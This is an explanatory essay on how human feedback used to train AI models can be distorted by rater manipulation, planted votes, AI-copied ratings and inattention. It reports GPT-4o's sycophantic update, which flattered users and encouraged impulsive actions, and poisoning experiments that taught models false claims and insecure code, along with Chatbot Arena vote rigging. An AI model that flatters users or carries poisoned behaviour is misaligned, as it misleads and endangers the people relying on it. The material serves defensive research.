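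OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which many more people used. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

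OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Meta's experiment is better evidence, since only the weight on hearts differed between versions. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. But as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so a developer could keep the thumbs-down ratings and give less weight to the thumbs-up ones.

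A larger group doesn't fix this problem and may make it worse. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users and later called this the wrong decision. A trial with ten times as many people would probably have produced the same result with a smaller margin of error, making the experts' doubts easier to dismiss.

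### Raters who exaggerate

Suppose three clinicians rate from 0 to 10 how strongly a medical chatbot should urge users to see a doctor. Their honest ratings are 5, 6 and 7, and each wants the final setting as close as possible to their own.

| What the three report | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 (all honest) | 6 | 6 |
| 5, 6, 10 (the third exaggerates) | 7 | 6 |
| 0, 6, 10 (the first exaggerates too) | 5.3 | 6 |

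If the developer uses the average, the third clinician can get exactly the setting she wants by reporting 10. The first then has a reason to report 0. With the median, neither gains by exaggerating, because it doesn't matter how far above or below the middle report theirs is. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace this result to the economist Hervé Moulin. It holds when people choose a point on a single scale and each likes the outcome less the further it is from their ideal.

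When everyone is honest, the median is less accurate than the average. If the clinicians were estimating a fact and their errors followed a normal distribution, the median of three estimates would be about as precise as the average of 2.2 estimates. A large group using the median would need 57% more people to match the precision of the average.

Adding raters limits how far one person can move the average by exaggerating. On this scale, one of three raters can move it by at most 3.3 points, and one of a hundred by 0.1. But if most raters exaggerate, the average mainly shows how many want the score higher and how many want it lower, and hiring more raters like them doesn't fix that.

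Training a model involves many qualities at once, which creates more room for manipulation. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study whether a training method can be strategyproof, meaning that no rater can ever gain by misreporting. In one of their examples, two raters choose between two kinds of answer. If we suppose that the first rater cares only about plain wording and the second only about completeness, it works like this:

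| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Completeness | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total benefit, both honest | **1** | 0.75 |
| Total if the first rater pretends to dislike completeness | 0.5 | **0.75** |

A method that maximises total benefit should choose A. But if the first rater claims to dislike completeness as much as she likes plain wording, A appears worthless to her and the method chooses B. She gains 0.25 and the second rater loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one such rater can make the final policy almost arbitrarily bad. MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, isn't strategyproof either.

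They also prove that any strategyproof method with $k$ raters will, in some situations, deliver at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. The proof treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can produce a bad result for nearly everyone. The worst case gets worse as the group grows, from at most a third of the best possible benefit with three raters to at most a hundredth with a hundred.

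Kleine Buening and colleagues then propose a method that is nearly strategyproof under narrower conditions. It fits a separate preference model to each rater's comparisons and works out how uncertain each one is. For every quality, such as plain wording, it takes the median of the raters' weights. Finally, it picks the policy that does best if the uncertain weights turn out as unfavourably as possible. Leaving out constants and minor terms, its average benefit falls short of the best possible by at most

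$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of qualities and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each rater. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the group grows. The second comes from uncertainty about each rater's weights, and it grows with the group. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, or eight times as many in total.

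The method also assumes that the policy can vary every quality independently, which removes the conflicts between raters that make the general problem so hard. But a real chatbot can't make an answer both as short as possible and as complete as possible, so the guarantee may not hold for it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests the less ambitious approach of using voting rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, such as those that always choose the option that beats every other by majority vote, if one exists.

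Honesty is easier to encourage when reports can later be checked against the truth. Hao and Duan consider a navigation app whose users report how likely a road is to be congested. The platform averages their reports and trains a model on the result with DPO. Road sensors later show who was right, and the platform gives accurate users more weight in the next round. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then each user's best strategy. The total shortfall compared with following the most accurate user from the start grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large after 100 rounds. If the platform uses the median report instead, the average shortfall never disappears, because even a perfectly accurate user gets no extra influence. The weighting approach would suit diagnoses that a later test confirms, but not questions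 such as how blunt a warning should be, which no later measurement can settle.

Most of this research is about what raters could do, and there is little evidence of how often they distort their ratings to steer a model. However, Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, falsely claim experience or personal characteristics to qualify for better-paid work. A developer who recruits nurses through such a marketplace should check their credentials.

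### Votes planted by outsiders

Anyone who can rate a public chatbot's answers may be able to influence its training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. They tried to teach two small open models false claims and bad habits by mixing these users' votes with ordinary feedback and training mainly with KTO.

With 200 planted votes among 2,000, one model chose false statements about invented creatures as much as 65% of the time in a multiple-choice test, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

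The planted votes had much less effect when the model had to answer in its own words. It usually reverted to what it already knew about the creatures and the news. Even when half of 10,000 votes were planted, it produced false content in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions after 200 planted votes. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing habit than to replace what it knows. They also conclude that DPO is about as vulnerable as KTO, but their figures for DPO are far lower, at 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers.

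A larger crowd offered little protection, because the effect depended mainly on the number of planted votes, not their share. A hundred planted votes were enough for a clear effect on the multiple-choice test. When the researchers diluted them with 10,000 ordinary votes, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The ordinary votes probably offered little protection because they concerned other questions and so did not contradict the planted ones. More raters help if many of them judge the same answer, as they do on Community Notes, but not if each person rates a different conversation.

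Public leaderboards have the same weakness. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and their votes determine the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) uses a simulation to estimate that, without defences, roughly a thousand votes could change a chosen model's ranking. The site's developers, who worked with the researchers, already limited how fast people could vote, blocked bots and looked for malicious users, and were adding logins and a test to tell people from programs.

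These measures make an attack harder but can't rule it out. If a site accepts ten votes a day from each account, 100 planted votes take one account ten days or ten accounts one day. A developer can also ignore an account's votes until it has a record of sound ratings. Reliability weights similarly give more influence to people with better records. But a patient attacker can vote honestly for weeks and then use the resulting influence on a single topic.

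Filters on votes can discard honest ones. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) proposes suspending users who repeatedly cast the same vote, and discarding votes that strongly contradict the models' past results. The second filter works even when an attacker has many accounts, but it also removes the vote of a specialist who notices a dangerous mistake by a usually excellent model. The researchers conclude that a thorough defence is difficult. For a medical system, it would be safer to have pharmacists check a sample of the ratings before training, particularly where many new votes concern the same drug.

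### Raters who let AI do the rating

Paid raters can save time by asking an AI system for the answer. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that companies had fired several contractors for doing this while working on OpenAI's models. Some of the projects involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said people lose their jobs for it "all the time", and another admitted doing it. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, says it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

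People who submit AI-generated work are hard to catch. An internal document told reviewers not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Cox's sources describe the practice as common, but the report gives no measured rate.

Researchers have measured how often crowd workers use AI for writing tasks. In 2023, *Crowd workers widely use LLMs for text production* estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used AI to summarise texts. Later surveys found rates from under 10% on Prolific, a platform for research participants, to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Asking workers not to use AI and blocking copy and paste can cut its use by about half. But these studies often depend on the text people submit or how they type it. *Chatbots Are Undermining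 Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, for example, analysed the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific. A rater who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves much less evidence, so the rates for this work are largely unknown.

Ratings copied from an AI model may look better than honest ones. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 people recruited online labelled texts from published studies, and their labels agreed with those of trained human coders less than AI models' labels did. A developer who judges raters by their agreement with experts could therefore keep the ones who cheat.

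A crowd's majority vote can become less accurate when raters stop making independent errors. Suppose 101 raters are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, so their majority is right 98% of the time. Now 40 of them start copying the answers of one AI model, which is right 80% of the time. The average rater becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time. When the model is wrong, all 40 copiers are wrong together, and the other 61 raters almost never favor the right answer by enough to outvote them.

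A larger group doesn't help if the same share of raters copy the model. When honest raters are right 60% of the time, even a huge crowd does no better than the model once more than about one in six raters copy it. If the honest raters are experts who are right 80% of the time, the threshold is 37%. When raters copy from the same model that the developer is training, their ratings may also be biased towards its answers, because many models favour their own.

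### When attention runs out

Careless raters are expensive even when nobody cheats. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and AI models interpret the word "they", hired 41 crowd workers and had to discard the work of 23. It still paid all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33.

Another of Cox's sources, a contractor who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too, and this is partly right. If careful raters prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time, a preference model learns a reward gap of 1.39 between the answers. If a tenth of the raters choose at random, the better answer still gets the higher reward, but the gap falls to 1.21, or to 0.94 if that tenth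 always choose the worse answer.

Adding raters to a group can reduce the effort its accuracy depends on, because each rater's vote becomes less likely to decide the result. Among three independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, one person's vote decides the majority verdict in 48% of cases. Among 101 such raters, it does so in about 1%. Even a conscientious rater may reasonably wonder why they should spend five minutes checking a drug interaction when their vote will almost never matter.

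The amount of work also grows much faster than the number of people willing to do it. Suppose a community supplies a million ratings a year, and a single rating has a reliability of 0.3. With 100,000 AI outputs to judge, each output gets ten ratings, and their average has a reliability of 0.81. With 500,000 outputs, each gets two ratings, and the reliability falls to 0.46. New members would help if they were as competent as the existing ones. X's Community Writer withdraws weak notes early to limit the burden on raters, but persuasive false notes would add to it because they take longer to check.

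Tired raters are also likely to judge less independently. Someone with a hundred answers left to read may follow the votes already on the screen, trust whichever answer looks more polished, or ask an AI system for a summary. Their mistakes then resemble other raters' mistakes, so adding more people no longer cancels them out. Developers can hide earlier votes, pay for time instead of the number of ratings, and keep batches short. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gave each crowd worker only 20 texts for this reason.

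Check questions can catch inattentive workers, but a developer can't easily put them into the private conversations of ordinary users. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest secretly using a stronger and a weaker model to write the two answers that a user compares. The probability that the user picks the stronger model's answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

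where $\mu$ is how often careful users prefer the stronger model and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone who reads carefully. If $\mu$ is 0.7, a careful user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a guesser 50%. An EM algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness, and the developer trains only on votes from attentive users.

Ten votes are too few, because a guesser could easily pick the stronger model seven times by luck. With 100 votes, a cut-off of 60 would misjudge fewer than 3% of either group. The method therefore works best for heavy users, whose needs may differ from those of someone who asks one question about warfarin. It also classes users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style as careless. In a specialist field, some of the users it removes may be experts who noticed that the stronger model was wrong.
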